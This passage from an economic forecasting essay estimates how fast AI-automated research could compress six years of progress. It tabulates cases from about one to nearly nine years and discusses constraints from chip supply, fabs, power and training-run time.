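In the second line, each unit of research input adds the same amount to efficiency. As efficiency rises, that amount becomes a smaller percentage gain, so ideas get harder to find. If g is 3 and both b and s are 1, efficiency triples every year, as it has in the past.

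| | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in compute (g) | 2-fold, if lithography machines run short | 2.5-fold, the pace of new capacity in late 2026 | 3-fold, the pace of 2025 |
| Gain from other users' chips (b) | None | 2-fold | 3-fold |
| Gain from AI labour (s) | 2-fold (ceiling at ρ = −1) | 6-fold (100 times the labour at ρ = −0.2) | 32-fold (ceiling at ρ = −0.2) |
| Time for six years of progress | 8.7 years | 5.4 years | 3.4 years |

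In the slow case, progress is slower than in the past even though AI is doing research, because the slowdown in compute growth outweighs the gain from AI labour. The fast case uses the most favourable value of every input and still takes more than three years. As long as labour can't fully replace compute, extra researchers bring an early burst of progress, after which compute growth determines the rate of progress.

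Changing one number at a time in the fast case shows which estimates most need refining. The takeoff lasts 3.4 years in the original fast case, 5.1 if compute only doubles every year, 4.7 if AI labour merely doubles research input, and 4.4 without other users' chips. The growth of the chip supply has the largest effect, although forecasts of takeoff speed often discuss it less than the abilities of AI researchers.

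#### Effects of AI on demand and supply

These cases hold the growth of compute fixed, but a takeoff would change it. Better models earn more money, so developers would order more chips. AI could also help design chips and run fabs. Suppose these effects raise the yearly growth factor of compute by a third, but only after 30 months, because new fabs take two to three years to build. This shortens the takeoff by about 20 months in the slow case but by less than two months in the fast case, where most of the takeoff is over before the new fabs open.

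Improvements that don't need a new fab can arrive sooner. If AI made existing chips run experiments twice as efficiently, research input would double immediately. Forecasters have to avoid counting this gain twice, since algorithmic efficiency already includes faster software.

#### The next constraint

When one shortage ends, another usually becomes the limit. In the fast case, AI removes the shortage of research labour, so compute for experiments becomes the limit. Developers then take other users' chips, until three companies that started with a quarter of the world's compute have three-quarters of it. With little left to take, further growth depends mainly on new chips, which need buildings with power. If power arrives six months late, a takeoff of 3.4 years could last up to six months longer, unless developers can put the chips in older data centers.

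Time is the next bottleneck. Large training runs take about two months, so a company can do about 20 of them one after another in 3.4 years but only six in a year. Smaller runs can replace only some of the large ones. Skills that depend on slow real-world results, such as drug development, may lag throughout the takeoff.

#### A takeoff of about a year

The forecast so far assumes that ρ is negative. If Whitfill and Wu's first estimate is right and σ is 2.58, labour can replace compute without limit. Better algorithms then let the same chips run more AI researchers, who find further improvements, so research input rises as ideas get harder to find. An AI workforce that began with about eleven times the research input of the human workforce it replaced could make six years of progress in one, even if compute only tripled, and shortages with lead times of two or three years would hardly matter.

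The full range therefore runs from about one year to nearly nine, and the shortest case depends more on one badly measured number than on fabs or power stations. Much of the disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo is about how likely that case is. AI companies could narrow the range. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment that randomly assigns research teams different amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.
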